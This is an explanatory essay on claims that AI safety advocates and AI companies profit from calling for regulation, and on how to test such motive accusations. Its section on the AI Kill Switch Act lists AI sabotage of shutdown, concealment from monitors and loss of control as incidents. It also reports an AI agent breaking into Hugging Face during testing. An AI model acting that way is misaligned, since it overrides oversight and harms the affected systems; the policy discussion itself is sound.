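# Accusations that AI safety advocates stand to profit from their positions, and how to judge them

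## What is being demanded, and who is accused of profiting from it

AI safety advocates think that advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale, including human extinction, and want its makers to test it, keep control of it or build it more slowly. Opponents often reply that advocates take this view for money, influence or a better market position. This is a motive accusation, a claim that someone holds or voices a position because they gain from it. Critics make it against charities, academics and politicians, and also against AI companies, whose case is more awkward because they sell the technology they warn about.

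In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked his own industry to slow down and let outside inspectors in. He remarked in passing that critics accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture when it argues for regulation. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

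In an article that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Associated Press reporters suggested that the companies stood to gain political advantage before the November midterm elections, and that they and their investors stood to make money once the shares went on sale to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the market-data firm PitchBook, told the reporters that the companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat". In his account, investors, chipmakers and cloud providers prefer the company that looks safest, which makes it harder for smaller competitors to grow even without any law.

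Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had just paused training of its most advanced models. Others in the same article suspected something different. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he feared a catastrophe and still fears one, thinks the companies' talk dissipates the political will to prevent it.

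### The people in the argument

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell products, face competitors and answer to investors, so critics can find some support for almost any accusation about their motives. Not everyone in the AI business wants a slowdown, though. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told President Trump that there had been too much alarm, and Nvidia has a financial interest in fast development because developers who build faster buy more chips.

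Researchers at universities and independent institutes earn nothing when a rule holds back an AI company's competitor. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation and Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who discussed emergency shutdowns with Peter Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), speak as researchers, not as sellers of a model. People in their position may still want grants, attention or an invitation to testify.

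Advocacy nonprofits live largely on donations, so the question is who their donors are and whether those donors also own part of an AI company. A law that made testing compulsory would bring work to evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. Some evaluators, like METR in Berkeley, are nonprofits themselves. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the U.S. government's own testing centre, now works for the evaluator Transluce. He told the Associated Press that AI companies want to write their own audit terms and choose their own graders, and aren't asking for more oversight from his former agency. Stosz has a stake in who does the grading, but he is also criticising companies that his present employer works with.

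Venture investors fund young companies, some of which build on open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it and no one can recall it. A developer required to keep a shutdown switch can easily do so for copies on its own servers, but cannot do so for copies on other people's. Investors and open-weight developers therefore also have a financial stake in the rules, although investors are better known in this debate as accusers. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Marc Andreessen has made similar charges.

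Politicians stand to gain votes and office. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Proposing a tough bill can help a politician's career regardless of the bill's merits. Opposing one can also help a president who counts on AI for economic growth and has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax".

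A charge that fits one of these groups may not fit another. Accusing someone of seeking rules that cost competitors more makes sense only if they sell a product, so it doesn't fit a philosopher on a university salary. Nor does the charge of exaggerating danger to attract donations fit Anthropic, which gets its money from customers and investors. Accusers often ignore these differences. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) treats the company, evaluators, nonprofits and donors as a single operation. It claims that Amodei's rules would hand control of AI to bodies that Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement jointly run. (Effective altruists try to direct money and work to where they do the most good, and have funded much of AI safety research.) Shared funders and friendships are a fair reason to ask how independent an evaluator is, but they don't show that Anthropic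 controls these groups. On the day Amodei published his proposals, staff at two safety nonprofits, LawAI and the AI Futures Project, publicly attacked the company's lobbying or its plan.

### The controls in dispute

"Regulation" covers several different demands, and a person can support one of them and fight the next.

- Pre-release testing means that somebody checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public gets it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares it to the certification of aircraft. Qualified third parties would test large models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a release.
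- Licensing goes further, because the developer needs permission to operate and can lose it. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. The Trump administration has since ruled out mandatory licensing before release, in an executive order that The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes.
- Audits check whether a company does what it claims to do. Amodei wants "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.
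- A kill switch is a required means of shutting down an AI system, by its developer or on a government's order.
- Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want one: their bill would halt advanced development until a new federal department had its staff and its safety rules in place, and would ban superintelligent AI for good.

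### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The kill switch is the simplest of these controls when a system runs on one company's own servers. Vermeer told Hall that you "literally unplug a cable", but he called doing the same around the world almost impossible. Nitzberg suggested chips that stop working unless a signal from the authorities arrives every minute. Vermeer also worried that companies have little reason to use a kill switch even if they own one, because a company that shuts its system down falls behind competitors. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said lawmakers may need to make such switches mandatory.

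Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to that effect on 23 July 2026. The sponsors' text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write the rules. A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users or individual accounts, and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

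The bill defines such an incident as any of the following, so long as it happens outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
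- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

After determining that an incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask him to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Fines would run to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

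The exception for testing may leave a large gap in the bill. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover it. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

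The definition of a covered company matters most to an argument about motives. The bill applies only to a company that operates a system built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers it to others, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial operation is exempt. The bill would not apply to a start-up with $50 million in sales, so anyone who claims that it would crush start-ups has to explain how. But the Secretary must update the definitions every year, and must balance the burden on small businesses against national security, the abilities of the systems and the way developers release their model weights. A company that wanted to turn the law against its competitors would lobby over those updates.

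### Capture, bootleggers and conflicts of interest

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, summarises it as small, well-organised groups lobbying the legislators who oversee their trade and getting rules that suit them. For example, a town's taxi board whose members all own taxi firms might keep finding reasons to refuse new permits. Passengers would pay more, though the board might sincerely believe it was protecting them.

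In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the name "Bootleggers and Baptists" to a coalition in which some support a rule on principle and others because they profit from it. His example is a ban on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists support it because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition for one day a week. People have long sought such rules. Yandle recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that thirteenth-century London weavers got a provision about cloth into Magna Carta.

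In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle later applied the theory to Altman's request for a licensing agency. Altman's appeal to human survival makes him a Baptist, Yandle wrote, and perhaps a sincere one ("who can know?"). He also looks like a potential bootlegger, because a company that helps set the standards for everyone else gains a first mover's advantage. R Street applies the theory to safety advocates as a group and calls many of them "undoubtedly sincere". The theory can apply even if nobody is lying, but somebody must profit from the rule, and Altman's sincerity or insincerity can't establish that.

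A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias a person's judgement or statements, whether or not it does. A doctor who owns part of a scanning clinic has one each time she sends a patient there. The patient may well need the scan, but people still want to know about the clinic and might like a second opinion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this kind of objection to Amodei. He is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still doesn't want the head of the company that is winning the race to set the pace for everyone. A motive accusation is much harder to prove than a conflict of interest, because one has to show that the stake produced the opinion, not just that the stake exists.

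### Profit from rules, and profit from their absence

So far most of the accusers have alleged that the companies gain by asking for restraint. In posts reported by The Indian Express, the AI researcher Eli David argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were putting off their share listings because the filings would reveal losses, and that a slowdown would let them save money on training new models. That explanation now looks weaker for Anthropic, which listed its shares that autumn. Sacks made the simpler point that companies at the frontier can slow down whenever they like, without anyone's permission.

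The opposite accusation is that Anthropic profits from the absence of strict rules and uses talk of safety as cover. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, liked much of Amodei's November essay but didn't believe the company would act on it. In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei would presumably point first to the state laws in California, New York and Illinois that he says Anthropic helped to pass, though those mostly require disclosure.

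A company that wants expensive rules to burden its competitors should lobby for strict ones, while a company that wants to be left alone should lobby against them, so it is hard to make both charges against one company over the same rule. A company could also want something in between, rules too weak to change anything but official enough to work as a stamp of approval. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project had this in mind when they warned of "safety-washing or regulatory capture." An accuser who doesn't specify which of these he means can count anything the company does as proof.

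A fair judge of such an accusation, whether it comes from an investor, a nonprofit or a rival company, has to answer these questions, roughly in this order, and to put them to the accuser as well:

1. Which motive exactly does the accuser allege?
2. What does the accused person or organisation stand to gain or lose, how much, and who would pay it?
3. Would the rule in question, as its authors have drafted it, actually deliver that gain?
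4. Has the accused behaved as someone with that motive would behave, or given up things that such a person would have kept?
5. What do well-informed people think who gain nothing either way?
6. If the motive is real, what does it change about the argument for the rule?

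## Identifying which motive is alleged

Accusers in the AI debate often say "regulatory capture" or "fear-mongering" without elaborating. People use those words for at least six different accusations, and each one needs different evidence. Someone who thinks that Anthropic wants to shut out start-ups has to show that a rule would do so, while the charge that talk of extinction crowds out other problems requires evidence that it draws attention away from them. Many accusers make two or three of these charges at once.

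### Keeping competitors out

The most common accusation is that large AI companies ask for rules because smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow them. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", where a company gains from a burden because it hurts its competitors more. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $5 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $50 million. If the small company left the market, the large one could gain its customers after spending only $5 million on its own audit.

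Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this charge in June 2023 in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists, but took his example from Prohibition instead of Sunday closing laws. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) reports that he went further in a podcast the next month. He said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could do business without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". He thought they were lobbying against open-source models as well as start-ups. As a precedent, he cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 crisis. He said the banks' own lawyers and lobbyists wrote much of it, and the biggest banks remained dominant. Andreessen's firm declined to tell Confino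 which AI companies he meant.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, similarly told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that spring, replied that he had left to speak freely about the danger, which didn't fit a plot by big technology companies. This answers the accusation well for Hinton, but not for the executives who stayed.

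On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said it was responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traced the quarrel to SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill before it passed. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could help the whole industry.

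Others then argued about Anthropic's sincerity. The investor Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys", but Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, pointed out that Hoffman's firm had invested in it. Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), gave a more useful opinion in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Drawing on years of weighing corporate claims, he concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He may well be right, but Anthropic's sincerity, like Altman's, doesn't determine whether the rule would be profitable.

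By August 2026, Sacks was writing that Anthropic wanted "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China raced ahead. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture that weekend by saying that everything depends on "what the 'regulation' consists of". He said that Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it favours exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

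Kahn mostly took Amodei's side. He wrote that large restaurant chains probably do find food-safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that regulation must end in monopoly, but it is less useful for frontier AI, where there are few companies to begin with.

Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it came off as "a bit of ...". In the remarks quoted in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, he didn't say what motive he suspected, so his accusation is very hard to check.

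*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's second essay, of 30 November 2026, met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". This time Sacks pointed to a number in a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which counted a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* explained that today's leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A passage that Hot Air reproduced added that even California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Amodei had just written that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Anyone with the draft can check whether Sacks or Amodei is right, but would also need to look for a separate exemption for companies with low revenue,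 because a computing threshold alone doesn't determine which companies would bear the costs.

For this accusation to hold, the rule must cost small competitors more in proportion to their size, and the company must gain more from their absence than it spends on complying. Lowe Doescher (2026) offers a motive in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, arguing that Anthropic can't afford to lose the "effective oligopoly" in AI unless its revenue keeps accelerating. But a company's need for protection isn't evidence that a particular bill would provide it. If the company also proposes exemptions for small competitors and defends them in negotiations, the accuser has to explain why it would do that while trying to shut those competitors out.

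### Advertising by alarm

When a company says its model is too dangerous to release, the warning can also promote the model, because customers and investors may conclude that it is very good.

Some researchers accused OpenAI of hype in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly fluent paragraphs, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger turned out smaller than OpenAI had feared, which is consistent with exaggeration but also with being careful about something it didn't yet understand. OpenAI had no commercial product to advertise at the time, though it did need money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

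Seven years later, in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, made the accusation himself, describing Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find security flaws in software, as "fear-based marketing". Shortly afterwards OpenAI restricted one of its own tools. A company might restrict a tool as fear-based marketing or because it thinks the tool is risky, and an outsider can't tell which from the restriction alone.

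Critics said much the same when Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how far the model behaves as its makers intend). One of the posts that Hot Air reproduced called this "incredible PR alchemy", in which Anthropic, having missed its schedule, "rebrands the delay as heroic moral restraint". The post gave no evidence of a missed schedule, but people outside the company cannot rule one out, which is one reason to want evaluators inside.

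Some of Anthropic's harshest critics complain that warnings about AI are bad for business. The investor Gavin Baker, whose comments started the August argument, blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and worried that this was making business difficult for the whole industry. In Kahn's account, Amodei replied that warnings weren't the main cause. He attributed the public's dislike to "a crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered on their promises. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have shared some of Baker's worry. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cited a CNBC report that the company's share-listing documents would name the backlash against AI as a risk to the business. Such documents list almost every risk lawyers can think of, so this is weak evidence against the idea that fear is good for sales.

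Fear could still benefit one company while hurting the industry, if frightened customers turn to the supplier that sounds most responsible. An accuser who alleges this motive has to show that the warning goes beyond what the company's own evidence supports, and that it attracts more business to the company than it drives away. Independent testers can help check whether the warning is exaggerated. If they find the danger that the company described, the warning is true, though the company may still profit from it.

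### Drawing attention away from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who had together written a well-known critique of large language models, objected within days. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and overlooked what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Unlike Andreessen, they wanted more regulation, aimed at the companies' present conduct.

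Sarah Shoker's complaint in 2026 that talk of extinction distracts from military uses of AI belongs here too. So does one from Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at Surfshark, who told TechRadar that warnings about AI threatening humanity can amount to a "marketing move". He called the threat "fictional" and said the real problems were automated scams and intimidation. Surfshark sells cybersecurity products to consumers, so Kaciulis too has an interest in which threats they worry about.

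The reasoning behind all three is that attention is limited, so a legislator who spends a year on superintelligence doesn't spend it on fraud. But honest warnings could have that effect too. The argument becomes an accusation about motive only if the speaker wants the distraction, which requires having something to gain from it. An AI company whose products are causing the present harms would gain, but a philosopher who has worried about extinction for twenty years would not, however much attention she takes up.

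People on the safety side have answered that the quarrel is the distraction. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* pointed to lobbying by companies that want neither kind of rule. It counted about thirty lobbyists at Meta and cited an IBM executive's figure of around ten who worked on AI full time. This is a good reason for the two camps to stop fighting each other, but it doesn't answer the question about attention. Amodei could offer a different defence, because his warnings cover more than extinction. EconoTimes notes that they include biological attacks and widespread job losses, and critics of the industry's present conduct also care about at least the job losses.

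The charge holds if worrying about distant dangers makes people worry less about near ones, and if the person who raises the distant danger benefits when the near ones are neglected. Researchers can test the first condition with experiments on readers.

### Living off donors, or acting for someone else

Advocacy groups don't sell AI, so their accusers focus on their funding. Some say the groups exaggerate because alarm keeps donations coming in. Others say they are a front for a donor or for some company's competitor.

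The National Interest's *The Threat of "AI Safety" to American AI Leadership* used both, describing an "AI Safety" lobby behind new regulation and citing reports of a billionaire-backed network of advisers in Washington. In *The Precautionary Empire*, written for Andreessen's firm, McCune (2025) said that the hostility to new technology comes from advocacy groups funded by philanthropic networks and "legacy corporations that benefit from stifling competition". He doesn't name the corporations in that passage, and he goes on to explain that the firm built its own political programme in response. Nolan reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained a month later of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was trying to make law for the whole country through California.

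Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, and in 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used that case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised the plan. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether Musk was involved. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that had worked on SB 53, made his subpoena public that October. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home and that it demanded private communications, including some with California legislators. He said that Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the same of his organisation.

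OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas by saying that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was backing it. That is a reasonable question to ask a group that joins a lawsuit, and Calvin's denial answered it directly. But OpenAI had also asked for documents about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's claims. Calvin saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics, and even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that it didn't seem great.

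In September 2026, suspicion fell on one researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and said that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, wrote that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon. Townhall added that in 2022 he had held a scholarship from the foundation of an early Anthropic investor, and that groups with funding from another investor were the first to spread his post.

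Even if all of this is correct, a publicist's help shows only that somebody planned the publicity, which people who resign in protest often do. It doesn't show that Coxon was insincere. It's also unclear why Anthropic's investors would pay for an attack on Anthropic. Townhall answers that regulation would protect the company, so they would eventually profit from the attack. The charge against Coxon therefore depends entirely on the earlier one about competitors, because if the rules wouldn't help Anthropic, its investors had no reason to arrange anything.

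Donors choose groups that already agree with them. A foundation that worries about AI will fund people who share that worry, so a grant alone doesn't show that money shaped their opinions. To support the charge, an accuser would need to find a group that changed its position after a grant, or one that keeps quiet whenever its donors' interests are at stake. If the alleged funder is a competitor, as OpenAI suspected, the accuser needs evidence of a payment or an instruction.

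### Selling the remedy

A law that requires audits creates business for auditors. Critics made this point in 2024 against Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety sponsored the California bill SB 1047 while he had a stake in Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems.

In 2026 two former White House officials, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, proposed in The New York Times that independent expert bodies should audit AI developers under government oversight. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* pointed out that Buchanan advises Anthropic, and argued that nearly everyone qualified to staff these bodies works for the companies or for institutes the companies support. The Times article had disclosed Buchanan's role in a parenthesis. The shortage of experts is a real difficulty, but any new field has it, and it would exist even if nobody had a selfish reason to propose audits.

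Most of the recent attacks are on METR, which Amodei named as a candidate to place staff inside AI companies. In a September post quoted by Townhall, Sacks wrote "Stop pretending METR is independent" because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* made the same complaint and traced some of METR's funding to a foundation with ties to Anthropic. It also reported METR's reply that it takes no money from AI companies. The same article says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

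If those reports are right, the sales motive fits Accenture far better than METR. But Accenture is a general consulting firm and isn't one of the advocates whose sincerity is in question. METR could gain influence and perhaps larger grants, which are real benefits but different from fees.

Townhall wanted someone at a hearing to ask "who hired the man wearing the badge". That question is about leniency, since an auditor who depends on Anthropic might go easy on it. Leniency would be a serious fault in the scheme, but it has little to do with why anyone asked for audits. The charge of selling the remedy applies only to an advocate who would collect fees, or who owns part of a business that would, and who wants the rule written so that customers have to use that business. If the law let any qualified auditor compete, or gave the work to a government agency, most of the alleged gain would disappear.

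### Using safety work to ward off binding law

Here the accusers think companies want less regulation. A company that can point to its own tests, principles and inspectors may persuade legislators that they needn't act. The suspicion is older than the current debate. In 2019 the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" after a run of scandals in order to steer governments away from strict rules.

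In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) develop this idea in detail, starting from the work of the legal scholar Tim Wu. In 2003, Wu described two ways for people to reduce the burden a law places on them. They can avoid the law, by acting so that it doesn't apply or nobody detects the breach, or they can change it, chiefly by lobbying. The file-sharing services Napster and KaZaA, for example, tried to avoid copyright law. Wu wrote about software as a means of avoidance, and Yew and Judge argue that technical work can also be used to change the law.

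Most of their examples of avoidance concern data. A messaging company that encrypts messages so that even it can't read them protects its users' privacy, but also avoids the expense of handing messages over to the authorities. Synthetic data, which a program generates to replace real people's records, may reduce bias, but can also let a company avoid rules on consent.

To show how companies influence future law, Yew and Judge discuss three practices:

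- Companies that design evaluations become the technical authorities on danger, and legislators may then settle for voluntary promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that".
- When companies present alignment techniques as automatic, it becomes harder to see the human labour involved, and harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.
- Open-source releases help research, and companies have also used them to ask for exemptions from regulation.

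Yew and Judge noticed that the word "nascent" recurs in the companies' submissions. In 2023 OpenAI urged the U.S. government to focus on maturing the "nascent" practice of evaluation. In 2024 Amodei wrote in response to SB 1047 that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". An immature science is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but this argument also benefits the companies that would have to obey them.

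Yew and Judge ask how these techniques affect the law, whatever anybody intended. They don't try to say which reason moved him, and they don't argue that the techniques fail to protect people or that companies describe them falsely. An accuser therefore can't cite Yew and Judge as proof that a company is insincere. Their list includes open-source releases, so their charge also applies to the developers whom Andreessen defends.

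Accusers usually go back to 2024 for conduct that fits the charge. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the government's AI Safety Institute to have their models tested. But when California's SB 1047 proposed to make documentation and review compulsory for the largest developers, large parts of the industry fought the bill "with all their might", according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, Ramzanali and Lenhart report, Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's idea of a self-regulatory body. They had an obvious reason to like the idea, since they would help to run their own regulator.

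Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applied the argument to Amodei's September essay. Amodei had compared METR's role to that of bank supervisors. Karpf replied that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, while METR can't punish anyone. He also remarked that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, thinks Anthropic's existence is itself harmful. He accepts that its staff are sincere, but says the company, by building AI, "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

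Amodei replied in November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves and outlined a law that would let the government block a model. As written, this proposal meets Karpf's point about punishment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

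Publishing an essay in favor of regulation commits a company to little, so the test is whether its support lasts as a bill acquires penalties. The charge that a company promotes safety to avoid binding regulation holds if it backs rules while they are voluntary or vague and withdraws its support once they would be binding, and if its voluntary measures replaced a law that might otherwise have passed.

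### Accusations that conflict

Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking both too much regulation and too little in the same draft bill. Sacks wrote on 17 October 2026 that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Mowshowitz, writing again as thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that it would override state laws without putting a "very strong federal standard" in their place.

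Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to this second complaint. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. He added that any override of state law should be narrow, and that the company would revise the wording to leave states a larger role. Mowshowitz thought this response was better than an unqualified defence of the draft but still unacceptable, because a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for.

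Sacks and Mowshowitz could both be right about the text, because a law can cover many companies and require little of each. But one bill would not normally let Anthropic escape regulation and also ruin start-ups, since duties too light to restrain Anthropic would usually be light enough for a start-up to meet. The exception is a bill that requires expensive paperwork but prevents nothing dangerous. An accuser who thinks Anthropic wrote such a bill should cite the clauses that impose this paperwork.

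Other accusations also conflict. Two of the posts that Hot Air reproduced against Amodei's November essay disagree about whether Anthropic is ahead. One says he wants to slow competitors so that the company can "stay ahead", and the other says he wants to slow them so that it can "catch up". Critics have suspected advocacy groups of working for Musk and of working for Anthropic, though the two have competing products. Baker believes Amodei's warnings are damaging the whole industry's business, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are advertising.

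Some charges can be combined. A company could talk about extinction to distract from present harms and so ward off laws about them. An auditor could profit from a rule that also shuts out start-ups. The accuser then has to prove each part with separate evidence.

| Charge | Usual accused | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rules shut out competitors | Frontier developers | Does the rule cost small competitors more in proportion, and does the company resist exemptions for them? |
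| Danger advertises the product | Frontier developers | Do independent testers find less danger than the company claimed, and do the warnings bring in more business than they lose? |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Frontier developers, sometimes nonprofits | Does concern about one danger reduce concern about the other, and does the speaker gain from the neglect? |
| Advocates live off donations, or act for a donor or competitor | Nonprofits, researchers who resign in protest | Did a position change with the money, or is there a payment or an instruction from the alleged sponsor? |
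| Advocates sell the remedy | Evaluators and people who own part of them | Would the advocate collect the fees, and does the rule steer customers to that business? |
| Safety work wards off binding law | Frontier developers, including open-weight developers | Does support fade once a rule has penalties, and did voluntary measures displace a law that might have passed? |

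## Finding out what each side stands to gain

Most of those tests need information about money, and much of it is public. Accusers often go wrong at the start by mixing up a stake in a company with a stake in a rule. A shareholder in an AI company gains whenever the company does well, for whatever reason. An auditor who would collect fees under a testing law gains from the law itself. For the shareholder, the gain from a rule is a product of two numbers:

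gain from the rule = value of the holding × percentage change in the company's value that the rule causes

Suppose an executive owns $100 million of shares. A law that raises the company's value by 2% makes her $2 million richer, and a law that lowers it by 5% costs her $5 million. Public documents usually give the size of her holding, which shows how much money she has at stake. To find out whether she would gain or lose, we have to read the law itself.

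### Where to look

The useful documents in the United States, with their gaps, are these:

- A company that sells shares to the public must file a prospectus, which covers its revenue, main owners and known risks. Investors can sue if it misleads them, so its statements about what earns money are more reliable than an executive's essay.
- Organisations that lobby Congress report every three months how much they spent and which bills they worked on. They don't have to report which side they took.
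- Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Many political nonprofits that give to super PACs don't have to name theirs.
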